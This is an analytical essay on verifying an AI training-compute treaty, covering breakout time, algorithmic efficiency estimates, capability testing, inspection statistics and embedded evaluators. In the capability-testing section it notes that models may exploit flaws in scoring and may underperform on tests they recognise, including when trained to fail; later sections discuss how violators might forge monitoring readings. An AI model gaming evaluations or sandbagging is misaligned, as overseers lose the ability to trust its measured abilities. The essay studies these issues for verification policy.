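The multipliers are uncertain because they extend one rule of thumb across a 10,000-fold increase in computation. Davidson acknowledges that a shortage of computation might prevent a software-driven explosion if nobody builds the extra chips. In that case, he argues, the plan would create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

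Plan A's answer is a threat to destroy the violator's chips. The United States would place nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement. Davidson sees three difficulties:

1. *Detection has to be fast and reliable.* A delay of several days could be too long, and the violator may have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring.
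2. *Destruction has to be fast.* The violator could have disabled the shutdown mechanism beforehand or sent troops to defend the sites. It could also copy the model out before losing the chips.
3. *The other side has to go through with it.* If the United States cheats, China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep them and join the race. The economic loss is certain and would include chip factories and robots as well as data centres.

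He worries most about the last of these. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works because each side holds back from striking first, this threat works only if the injured side is willing to strike. For an inspector, a breakout time of days rules out periodic visits. Instruments in the data centre would have to raise a dependable alarm within hours, and nobody has demonstrated such a system at a full-size site.

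Davidson leans towards the reverse arrangement, at least at first, which is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. This makes the open route to a dangerous capability take longer, because a violator has fewer permitted chips to take over. But it makes the hidden route faster, because software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Developers could reduce the leakage with better security and with algorithms that work only at large scale. He adds that governments could bring more chips online later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. He isn't sure which arrangement is safer, and the answer depends on which violator a government fears more. Negotiators therefore need at least two estimates of breakout time, one for hidden chips and one for permitted ones, because a single estimate would obscure this choice.

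### Choosing and measuring the endpoint

The sum also needs an endpoint that both sides would recognise. The September proposal's two dangerous capabilities lead to very different estimates.

Help with biological weapons is an absolute endpoint, because a model that gives a small group this ability is dangerous whatever other models exist. A violator might reach it by adapting an openly released model. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform in about seven hours. Training time is then negligible, and the estimate consists almost entirely of the time needed for adaptation. Chip counts are of little use for estimating that time. The biological laboratory work that follows adds time before an attack, but measurements in a data centre cannot detect it.

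Automated AI research is better suited to a breakout calculation because it needs large numbers of chips for a long time. If the fear is that one country will gain a decisive advantage from it, the endpoint also depends on how many chips others have. A secret project with 100,000 chips might gain its owner little if permitted developers have millions, but it could be decisive if other countries had dismantled their chips. A treaty that destroys most of the world's chips makes violations slower and easier to notice, but it also increases the advantage a country would gain from a successful violation.

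Tests of either capability have large errors. The most direct test for biological weapons is a randomised trial in which people without training attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with an AI model and some without. Suppose 5% succeed without the model and 10% with it. Researchers need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the usual 5% false alarm rate. A smaller trial may well find no significant difference, which is not evidence that the model is safe. Written questions are cheaper, but a correct answer doesn't show that a novice could carry out the procedure.

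Evaluators often measure a model's ability at research and software work by its time horizon. They record how long skilled people need for each task, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The result depends on choices that a treaty would have to settle, such as the required success rate. Suppose the odds of success double each time the task length halves. A model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks then completes 80% of 4-hour tasks, so its horizon is 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 4 hours at 80%. If horizons double every six months, models would reach a given horizon limit a year later under the 80% standard than under the 50% standard.

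Evaluators also have to decide how to score attempts in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Suppose that in 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, a model completes the task in 40, exploits a flaw in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count the exploits as failures, 57% if they leave them out, and 70% if they accept them. Its horizon is therefore below 16 hours under the first rule and above 16 hours under the other two. Long tasks are also expensive to write, so a test may contain few of them. A model that completes eight out of ten could have a true success rate between about 44% and 97%.

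A model may also do worse on a test than it could. Language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and a developer who wants a low score can train a model to fail. Even honest evaluators can underestimate a model if they don't give it the right tools or enough time. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, although a success does show that the model has it, once evaluators have ruled out leaked answers and scoring errors. Inspectors also can test only the models they are given, which won't include one trained in secret.

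### From the estimate to limits that inspectors can check

Negotiators can still use a breakout estimate to decide how sensitive inspections need to be. If training has to take at least a year at 40% utilisation, the most H100-equivalents that a violator can be allowed to hide are:

| Computation needed for the dangerous capability | Largest tolerable hidden stock | Share of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 |
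|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 0.004% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 0.04% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 0.4% |

Even 0.1%, the low end of the AI Futures Project's range, is more than a treaty could tolerate unless a dangerous capability needs well over 10^26 FLOP. Governments whose measurements aren't sensitive enough have to rely on the other parts of the sum, respond faster, or accept less warning.

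The treaty should limit chips, operations and access to sites, because inspectors can measure those. A clause requiring each party to stay at least two years away from a dangerous capability would lead to disputes over forecasts. A party could also violate it without doing anything, if researchers elsewhere published a better method.

A long breakout time also isn't evidence that nobody is cheating. It is counted from the start of a violation, and inspectors don't know that date. If they last had a full account of a country's chips eight months ago, a violation could have begun right after that, so a two-year estimate guarantees at most 16 months of warning, even if every visible site is in order today.

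## Revising the measurements as algorithms become more efficient

Every estimate of breakout time starts from the computation that a dangerous capability requires, and that amount keeps falling as developers find better network designs, training methods and data. Next year's model can match today's with fewer FLOP, so a treaty that fixes a limit in FLOP permits more capable models every year, even if every party complies and every measurement is correct.

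### What algorithmic efficiency means

Researchers compare two training methods by dividing the computation the older one needs to reach a given capability by the computation the newer one needs. If the older method takes 10^25 FLOP and the newer one takes 2×10^24, efficiency has risen by a factor of 5. "Method" includes the training data. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the gains, which would make "algorithmic" a misleading name for them.

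A run's effective computation is its actual computation multiplied by the gain. In the example, 2×10^24 FLOP with the new method are equivalent to 10^25 FLOP with the old one.

If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the computation needed for a fixed capability after t years is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the amount needed today. Everything in this formula depends on g, and published estimates of it run from about 2 to 60.

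### Estimates of the yearly gain

Most treaty proposals rely on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 3 each year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports its result as follows: the pre-training computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which later authors round to 3.

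Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model, and assumed that

score = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how strongly the score responds to computation and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, since these share a training method. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who only wants last year's score can therefore reduce the computation by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

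This result is very sensitive to k. Two of the Llama families imply annual gains of 4 and 5 times, while the third implies 20 times, and Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference. Their full range of estimates is 1 to 50 times a year. When they follow the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rises to 9 times a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training computation needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. It groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score level, fits a line through the models that set a new low for training computation. The computation falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by about 60 in a weighted average of the lines. The paper's overall estimate, which also takes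 other research into account, is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

A single model can distort trend lines like these. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. A reader of MIRI's post objected that two unusually inefficient models were driving its results. The author removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, and the reader withdrew the objection. Their predictions for the following year were fairly close, with the author expecting a 20-fold reduction and the reader about 13-fold.

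| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most efficient methods | 9 | 3–40 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | Author's overall view: 2–200 |

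(The first range converts the published halving times. Epoch AI gives 1.5–64 after an update of the data.)

The estimates differ partly because catching up is easier than leading. A follower knows the goal is possible, may have read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. MIRI's figure includes these advantages, whereas Ho and colleagues leave out models known to imitate stronger ones. MIRI's figure also includes gains from post-training and may be too high because developers increasingly tailor their models to the benchmarks.

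Several other estimates are near the low end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing research from 2024. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to larger training runs. Over the period it covers, computation grew almost 5,000-fold, while the methods that developers share became only 7.5 times as efficient. But the paper finds that the computation needed for a given capability differs by up to 61 times between developers. An inspector who applies the average rate to everyone could badly underestimate a developer with good private methods.

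The rate a treaty should use depends on whether any model already has the forbidden capability. If none does, a violator has nobody to copy, and the estimates of 3 to 10 are more relevant. If somebody reached that capability before the agreement, the violator is catching up, and 16 to 60 is the safer assumption.

### How quickly a fixed limit loses its effect

If a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and a treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives the time until a permitted run can produce that capability. It also shows how more efficient algorithms affect the earlier example of a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which needs 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP.

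| Yearly gain | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Hidden run after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 96 days | 32 days |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 48 days | 8 days |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 18 days | 27 hours |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 5 days | 2 hours |

At the middle rates of algorithmic progress, a hundredfold margin lasts less time than negotiators often need to agree on a treaty. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A comparable discovery could use up much of a treaty's margin between two inspections.

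### Do small runs benefit as much as large ones?

The formula assumes that g stays the same however small the run becomes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of those they tested individually improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations made a small transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

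The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to the largest typical runs of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimate that all the innovations together had raised efficiency 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period could be only about 20-fold.

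If this pattern holds, each new method helps less as the required computation falls, and small clusters stay harmless for longer. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 2×10^23 FLOP in a year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, such a cluster could train a model with the capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today after 5.6 years. If the yearly gain instead dropped to a factor of 1.5 once the requirement fell below 10^24 FLOP, reaching that capability would take 8.1 years.

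I would not rest a treaty on those extra years.

The largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 10^22 FLOP are extrapolations over several orders of magnitude. The work also covers innovations only up to 2023 and leaves out most improvements in data and post-training. Most importantly, the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, is about a hundred times the compute of the runs for which Gundlach and colleagues infer the big gains. A run just below that limit, though small by today's standards, may therefore benefit almost fully from new methods.

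### What happens to each measurement

The next table shows the effect after two years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so that reaching any given capability takes a ninth of the original computation. The chip figures are for a training run that lasts one year at 40% utilisation.

| Measurement | What it still shows | Change after two years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | Operations in a declared run | A run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what used to take 9×10^24 | Loses meaning |
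| Compute balance | Unexplained operations at a known site | Tolerable monthly remainder at the 100,000-chip site falls from 10% to 1.1%, for a limit that starts at 10^25 | Loses precision relative to the need |
| Chip counts | Which registered chips are present | Tolerable hidden stock falls from 7,900 to 880, for a capability that needs 10^26 today | Survives at a higher cost |
| Search for hidden sites | Sites above the detection floor | The site a violator needs shrinks from 79,000 chips to 8,800, for a capability that needs 10^27 today | Fails first |
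| Breakout time | A forecast | Hidden training run shrinks from 290 days to 32 | Expires unless recalculated |
| Capability tests | What a model can do | No direct change | Survives for models that inspectors can test |

Inspectors can count the operations in a declared run as accurately as before when algorithms improve, but the same number of operations can then train a stronger and more dangerous model. A 2026 certificate that a run stayed below 10^24 FLOP remains true in 2028, but a new run certified below the same limit in 2028 can produce a stronger model than the 2026 run did.

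In the compute balance, the errors of power meters and utilisation estimates come from the equipment, so they don't shrink with the limit. In the most favourable case for power meters, 1.5×10^25 FLOP a month could go unexplained at the example site. A violator using that gap would need almost seven months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Two years later, more efficient algorithms would let the violator reach the same capability in about three weeks.

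Chip counts remain more useful as algorithms improve because inspectors can match serial numbers exactly and can check more chips when the tolerable loss shrinks. With a register of 20 million chips, inspectors need to check about 5,800 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of 7,900 missing chips. For the same chance of finding one of 880, they need to check about 52,000, which is nine times the work but still feasible. The count also depends on inspectors seeing failed chips destroyed.

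Searches for hidden sites cannot be adjusted in this way, because the smallest site they can detect remains about 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if nobody tries to conceal it. A one-year run of 10^27 FLOP needs 79,000 H100-equivalents today. The number needed for the same capability falls below 10,000 after 1.9 years if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold each year, after 1.2 years if it grows sixfold, and after six months if it grows 60-fold. A one-year run for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP is already too small to detect. Better sensors help only a little, because the number of ordinary buildings that look similar rises steeply as the site gets smaller.

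More efficient algorithms shorten breakout time, though only the training part shrinks. In the earlier example, with chips and methods ready, a violation took 290 days of training and 60 of adaptation, while confirming a suspicion and responding took 240 days. At a gain of 3, the training time falls to 180 days after about five months, which brings the violation's total down to 240. From then on, the response takes at least as long as the violation, so a breakout estimate needs an expiry date.

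Capability tests directly measure what a trained model can do, so the developer's training efficiency doesn't matter. But the tests need regular replacement. Ho and colleagues observe that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. Their score combines results from different benchmarks and can link old tests to new ones, so inspectors could follow one scale over the life of a treaty.

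### Post-training, distillation and inference

Like efficiency gains, three other developments let a model do more than one would expect from its counted training computation, but they require different checks.

Post-training can bring sudden large gains. Epoch AI reports that on some science and mathematics tests, the step from conventional models to early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, improved results about as much as ten times more training computation would. If efficiency triples each year, that equals about two years of progress. Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for post-training gains because developers publish too little about how much computation post-training takes. A separate limit on post-training, such as the 10^23 FLOP in the treaty draft, has to fall over time like the main one. Inspectors also have to judge an old model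 by what it could do after further training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it into one that is.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training computation. If the counting rule ignores the teacher's training, this looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But distillation mostly reproduces abilities that some model already has, so it does little for a violator unless a dangerous teacher already exists. Once one exists, limits on the student's training offer little protection, and inspectors have to worry about who can copy the teacher or collect its outputs. Barnett notes that the largest open models fit in about a terabyte.

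More computation at inference can substitute for training. MIRI's post compares two Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one used roughly a tenth of the training computation and did better on the tests, but it took more computation to run because it wrote much longer answers. Part of the computation apparently saved in training had therefore moved to inference, which a training limit doesn't cover.

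Using more inference to make up for a weaker model is a bigger gap in verification for misuse by small groups than for large-scale automated research. If a model with 37 billion active parameters writes 10,000 tokens to answer a question, at two operations per parameter per token, the answer takes 7.4×10^14 FLOP, or about two seconds on one H100 at 40% utilisation. If the model needs a hundred times as many tokens to match a stronger one, each answer takes about three minutes. Someone who wants a few dangerous answers can wait that long. A project that needs a million such answers a day would keep about 2,100 H100s busy, which chip registers and the compute balance could detect.

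### Lowering the limit

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as efficiency rises. A schedule that assumes efficiency triples each year would cut a limit of 10^24 FLOP to 3.3×10^23 after one year and 3.7×10^22 after three. Everyone would know the figures in advance, and no committee would have to agree on them. But the schedule works only if the assumed rate is accurate. If efficiency actually grows sixfold each year, the limit will be eight times too high after three years. If it only doubles, the limit will be more than three times stricter than necessary and will block useful models for no benefit.

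The ceiling on unmonitored clusters would have to fall as well. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, it would reach a single chip after two and a half years if algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold each year, and after about eight months if it grew 60-fold. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. A falling limit can therefore work for some years, but it can't sustain the decades-long halt they have in mind.

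Regular reviews could replace the fixed schedule. A technical body would test new models, estimate the current rate and propose a new limit. This would correct mistakes, but always late, and it could not undo the training of models completed before the correction. With a yearly review, the limit would be three times too high on the last day of the year if algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, and 60 times too high if it grew 60-fold. Ho and colleagues suggest that their method could flag a sudden acceleration. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. That is accurate enough to justify an early review but not to change a limit automatically.

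Reviews also give each party a chance to obstruct. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. A government that benefits from a high limit could keep it by refusing to agree to a lower one.

### Starting with a safety margin

Negotiators can set the first limit well below the level they consider dangerous. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a margin of a factor m lasts ln(m)/ln(g) years. A tenfold margin therefore lasts 2.1 years if g is 3, 1.3 years if g is 6, and less than seven months if g is 60. To last five years when g is 6, the margin would have to be almost 7,800-fold. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the limit would then be 1.3×10^22 FLOP, close to the level at which the draft treaty only begins to monitor.

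A margin works from the first day and needs no later agreement. But it also bans more models that are harmless, and it immediately requires the precision that inspectors would otherwise need only years later. Barnett still recommends erring on the side of caution, because nobody can identify the point of no return before passing it.

### Counting effective computation

A treaty could instead limit effective computation, so that a run with a better method counts for more. Such a limit would in principle never need lowering, but inspectors would have to argue about effective computation, whereas they can measure actual computation. Suppose the limit is 10^24 effective FLOP and a developer performs 2×10^23 actual FLOP. If the inspector estimates the efficiency gain at 6, the run counts as 1.2×10^24 and breaks the treaty, but if the developer estimates it at 3, the run counts as 6×10^23 and complies.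 Both estimates of the gain would be well within the published uncertainty.

The gain also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can seem to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM and not at all relative to a standard transformer. A treaty would have to name one reference method and keep it permanently. It could set a fixed multiplier for each known technique, but secret techniques would have none, and multiplying the known ones together would overstate the total gain, as it did nearly threefold in their experiments. Effective computation is useful to a technical body that reviews the limit, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone of a violation.

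### Restricting research on algorithms

These remedies all adapt to rising efficiency. Scher and colleagues would also try to slow the rise by prohibiting research that makes general AI models more capable or undermines verification. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that capability depends on both computation and algorithms, so limiting only one lets capability keep growing through the other.

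Researchers disagree about whether a training limit would slow research on its own. Gundlach and colleagues think it might, because researchers may need large runs to benefit from the most important innovations, or even to notice them. Barnett is more pessimistic. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading models and estimates the computation behind each. By these estimates, half of the innovations would have been possible even if no developer had used more than eight H100s, which is half the size of the clusters the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Both views could be right, because a count of innovations doesn't show how much each one contributed, but the result means that much of the forbidden research could take place on unmonitored hardware.

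The restriction on research is easiest to check when someone uses the results in a training run. Under the draft treaty, monitored runs may use only techniques from an approved list. An inspector who re-executes part of such a run can see whether its code contains other techniques, and an unknown one would be evidence of forbidden research. This doesn't work for runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval.

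The discovery of more efficient algorithms is much harder to check because it requires no special materials and leaves nothing visible to satellites. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which they expect to work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If several well-known researchers disappeared into a secret programme, others might well notice. But Barnett points out that researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and that a state may refuse access to classified laboratories whether or not they do AI research. Monitoring researchers also achieves little if AI systems can do the research themselves.

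The restriction's scope is also hard to set. If Epoch AI is right that better data explains much of the progress, the restriction has to cover how developers select and generate data, as the draft's definition of methods does. But many companies do this kind of work for harmless products, so a rule broad enough to cover it would put a large part of ordinary software research under supervision. A narrower rule would miss much of the progress.

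An inspector therefore can't certify that no forbidden research is taking place, or estimate the probability of detecting it, as is possible with missing chips. The restriction could still be worth having, because slowing research would help the other measurements even if some research continued. If it lowered the yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to twofold, a hundredfold margin would last 6.6 years instead of 2.6.

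## Deciding whether the evidence is good enough

Every way of checking compliance with a training limit leaves some doubt, and more efficient algorithms add to it. Inspectors can reduce the doubt by combining several checks, but this helps less if the checks fail for the same reasons.

### Combining checks

Suppose three checks each catch a violation 60% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so together they catch it about 94% of the time.

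Now suppose that all three checks use readings from the same chips, and that there is a 30% chance that the violator can forge those readings, which would defeat all three. Each check catches 86% of violations when the readings are genuine, so its overall rate is still 60%. Together, the three catch nearly every violation when the readings are genuine, so their combined rate is about 70%. Adding more checks on the same readings couldn't raise it above 70%. Testing the checks one at a time wouldn't reveal this problem, because each would still catch 60% of violations, so testers have to attack the whole system.

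Checks also reinforce each other only if they cover the same route to a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, hidden work at a known site 94% of the time and a hidden site 30% of the time, they have about a 30% chance of catching a violator who knows these odds. A violator might also split a run between a known site and a hidden one so that neither part is large enough to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by halving the threshold for each part.

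### The cost of false alarms

If inspectors test 200 sites every month and the test has a 1% false alarm rate, they will get about 24 alarms a year even when nobody cheats, and few agreements would last through that many false accusations.

With three such tests, the inspectors can choose how many must agree before they accuse anyone. The table assumes that the tests are independent and that one real violation occurs each year, detectable in only one monthly round.

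| Rule for accusing | Chance of catching the violation | False accusations a year | Chance that an accusation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, used alone | 60% | 24 | 2% |
| Any of the three | 94% | 71 | 1% |
| At least two of the three | 65% | 0.7 | 48% |
| All three | 22% | 0.002 | 99% |

The 94% from the earlier calculation therefore comes with 71 false accusations a year. Requiring two alarms catches slightly more violations than a single test and cuts false accusations to about one every 17 months. This works only if the false alarms are also independent. A software update that changes how the chips draw power could set off two tests at once.

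An agreement can require more evidence for accusing a site than for asking it a question. If any alarm leads to a question, each site has to answer one about every three years, which is bearable.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could cover every route to a violation without the other layers.

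| Layer | What it adds | Readiness | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The most direct view of what chips compute | Features exist, but probably can't withstand a state | Sound chip designs and suppliers |
| Recorders on network cables | A record of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Vetted devices, and traffic the inspector can decrypt |
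| Power and other sensors, with re-execution | A separate estimate of total work | Needs new sensors, trusted clusters and better models of workloads | Vetted devices and a secure place to analyse results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Could start with little preparation | A willing person who knows enough |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions and slips | Could start with little preparation | Accomplices who lie badly |
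| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's consent | Already in use | Sources that other governments can't easily check |

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", but this seems overstated, and the layers may give much less protection than six independent checks would. All three technical layers depend on secure hardware and software to run the checks. A state that could compromise the machines analysing the evidence might defeat both the network recorders and the sensors. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and would also be harder for intelligence agencies to penetrate.

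The technical and human layers protect each other. To get around a chip's security, a state needs people to find a flaw, tamper with the hardware or alter the design, and any of them might disclose it. One interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company normally know about a design change, and that such a change leaves a paper trail.

The chip layer will probably take longest to make trustworthy. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Engineers can't repair most hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The Institute for Progress recommends prize competitions and government research programmes to speed up work on verification. It also recommends that US intelligence agencies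 develop ways to monitor computation without another country's cooperation, which would give the US government some evidence if the cooperative methods weren't ready.

### What staff can reveal

Large training runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. If 287 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 94%. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%. Both figures assume that people decide independently whether to report, so a threat that frightens everyone would lower them.

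The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists whistleblower protection among the verification mechanisms. Baker and colleagues describe how a whistleblower programme might work when a government is watching its own staff. The inspected party regularly sends relevant employees to a building that the inspector controls. Every visit lasts the same amount of time, so nobody outside can tell who reported something. Employees use a supervised computer to check the declarations about their own work. An employee who knows nothing about a secret project may still notice that the declared number of chips is wrong.

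Rewards could encourage reports, and paying them only after independent confirmation would discourage made-up reports. In interviews, inspectors would keep to agreed questions to protect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

All of this becomes weaker as AI systems take over engineering work and fewer people need to know about a run. Developers could be required to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

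### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would have continuing, employee-level access while a model is in development and could test whether it had reached agreed danger thresholds, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

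Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model isn't enough, because some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. Apollo tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the idea. But the argument also applies to training limits, because someone who can see which jobs are running may notice an undeclared one. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. They could test a declared FLOP total the same way.

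Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says some information, such as details of computation and training, is too commercially sensitive to publish, and that it will give evaluators deep access to its information instead. A treaty inspector would need much the same information about computation and training.

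OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

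CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees who, the company said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would make whistleblower programmes and interviews less reliable too.

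Embedded evaluators can't yet replace treaty inspectors. Companies admit them voluntarily, and a government that broke an agreement could order a company to exclude or deceive them. They would also cover only one side of an agreement at first. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but The Indian Express reports that current rules give independent outsiders no continuing role during development.

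### How much doubt is acceptable

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Mark Daley, who recounts the dispute in an August 2026 War on the Rocks article on AI verification, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, since inspections could enable spying as well as provide reassurance. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

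An invented example shows what the two numbers might have meant. Suppose 70 ambiguous tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 20% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 42% chance. A government would still have to decide which chance is enough, because statistics can't settle that.

American officials later developed standards for this decision. In the 1970s they defended arms agreements with Moscow as "adequately" verifiable, meaning that the United States would detect any cheating large enough to threaten its security in time to respond. The Reagan administration considered that too lenient and demanded "effective" verification, with more intrusive inspection. But in 1988 its arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, gave the Senate a similar definition, which required the United States to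 detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side any benefit from it. Officials still had to judge which violations were significant and how early they had to be detected.

Both standards allow for small violations, which matters when a training limit has a safety margin. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP but a dangerous capability needs 10^26. If 2% of its work is unexplained, the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be certified as compliant. But a violator using only that 2% would need four years to accumulate 10^26 FLOP, so a government might still call the verification adequate. If the limit were set at the danger level, or better algorithms had eliminated the margin, the government would have much less room to tolerate small violations.

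The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, scored the verification systems of 31 arms control agreements on six features, including the depth of access and the independence of inspectors. These scores help compare how thorough the systems are on paper, but a high score doesn't show whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with powers and precedents that let governments close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. On this view, it can be worth starting verification before it is good enough to support a strict limit.

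### Assurance and secrecy

Daley doubts that better technology will simply reduce the uncertainty. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold and allow monitoring of it, so that neither takes the other by surprise. His argument describes a cycle:

1. To be more certain, inspectors need more data about chips, utilisation and network traffic.
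2. The data also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.
3. The inspected party restricts access to protect these secrets, which leaves inspectors in doubt.
4. Better AI analysis finds more violations in the available data, but also more secrets. It can do the same with data that a rival stored years earlier.
5. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand more access, and the cycle starts again.

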